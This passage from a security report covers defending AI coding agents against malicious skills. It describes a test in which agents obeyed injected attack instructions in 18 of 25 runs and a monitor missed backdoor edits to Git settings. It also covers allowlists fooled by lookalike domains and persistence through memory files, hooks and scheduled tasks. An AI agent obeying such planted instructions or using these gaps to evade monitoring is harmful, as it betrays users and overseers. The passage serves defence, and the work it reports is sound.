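The test of AgentSpy used five attack scripts, one each for data theft, data destruction, denial of service, malware and a backdoor. Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max performed each task five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction, and AgentSpy raised an alert in 14 of those 18. It raised no alerts in the 32 runs without an attack.

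All four misses involved the backdoor, which added an attacker's address to the project's Git settings. The agent had permission to edit those settings, and the harm would come only later, when the agent sent code to that address. Because the test used only one script for each type of attack, it is weak evidence of how many other attacks AgentSpy would detect. The researchers found no significant slowdown, but with ten runs per condition they could have detected only a large one.

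AgentSpy observes actions without blocking them. This is useful in a trial before installation, because the attack runs to the end and the reviewer can see every step. But during real work, an alert may arrive after the keys have left the machine. The list of allowed hosts also depends on the reviewer's judgement. A reviewer who mistook stitch-design.ai for Google's domain might have added it to the list, and a connection to it would then have raised no network alert.

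Some unexpected connections are harmless. Bühler and colleagues examined 88 combinations of task and model in which the agent had passed every test. In eight of them, the agent had contacted a service irrelevant to the task. A company that investigates every new host will spend some time on harmless connections like these.

### Advice from government agencies

Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which covers risks from an agent's components and integrations. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the agencies list corrupted third-party components among these risks and warn that each component gives attackers another way in. That is a good reason to delete links a skill does not need.

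In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended minimal permissions, human approval for sensitive actions, and continuous monitoring of agents' behaviour and tool use. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reproduces the list, which also includes validating outside tools and dependencies before deployment. Validation before deployment would not have caught AIR's page swap, so monitoring matters just as much. The recommendations leave each organisation to decide how often to fetch a setup page again.

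The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes gaps that need attention before organisations can safely use the protocol in security-critical settings. TechInformed's summary lists poor approval procedures and limited audit logs among them. Without good logs, a company may be unable to tell which agents used a server before it turned malicious.

### Removing a resource after an attack

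Delisting a skill stops new installations from that registry but does not delete installed copies. According to Anthropic's documentation, custom skills do not sync between Claude Code, claude.ai and the API, so a company has to look for a malicious skill in each of them.

An inventory makes the search much faster. OWASP recommends recording each skill's name, version, hash, installation date, installer and latest scan. The inventory should also list the addresses each skill refers to. If a linked page becomes malicious, the company can find every skill that links to it, including copies under other names.

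Deleting a malicious skill's folder may not end the attack. OWASP describes skills that write instructions into the agent's memory or identity file, and those instructions remain after the user uninstalls the skill. A skill can also leave a scheduled task on the machine, or a hook that sends data to an outside server whenever the agent uses a tool.

OWASP's checklist for a confirmed attack includes isolating the affected agents, revoking stolen credentials, looking for signs that the attacker reached other systems, and notifying the registry. In practice, a company could proceed as follows:

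1. Disconnect the affected agents and block the malicious address for everyone else.
2. Save the skill, the linked page and the logs, because the attacker may restore the harmless page.
3. Revoke every credential the agent could read, using a machine the attack did not reach.
4. Delete all copies of the skill, then check the agent's memory, settings, hooks and scheduled tasks. If it is unclear what the attacker changed, reinstall the machine.
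5. Notify the registry and the people whose name or project the attacker imitated.

Anthropic recommends keeping the previous version of a skill so that a company can return to it quickly. This works if the new version introduced the problem. But after a page swap like AIR's, the previous version contains the same link, so the company has to remove the link before anyone uses the skill again.
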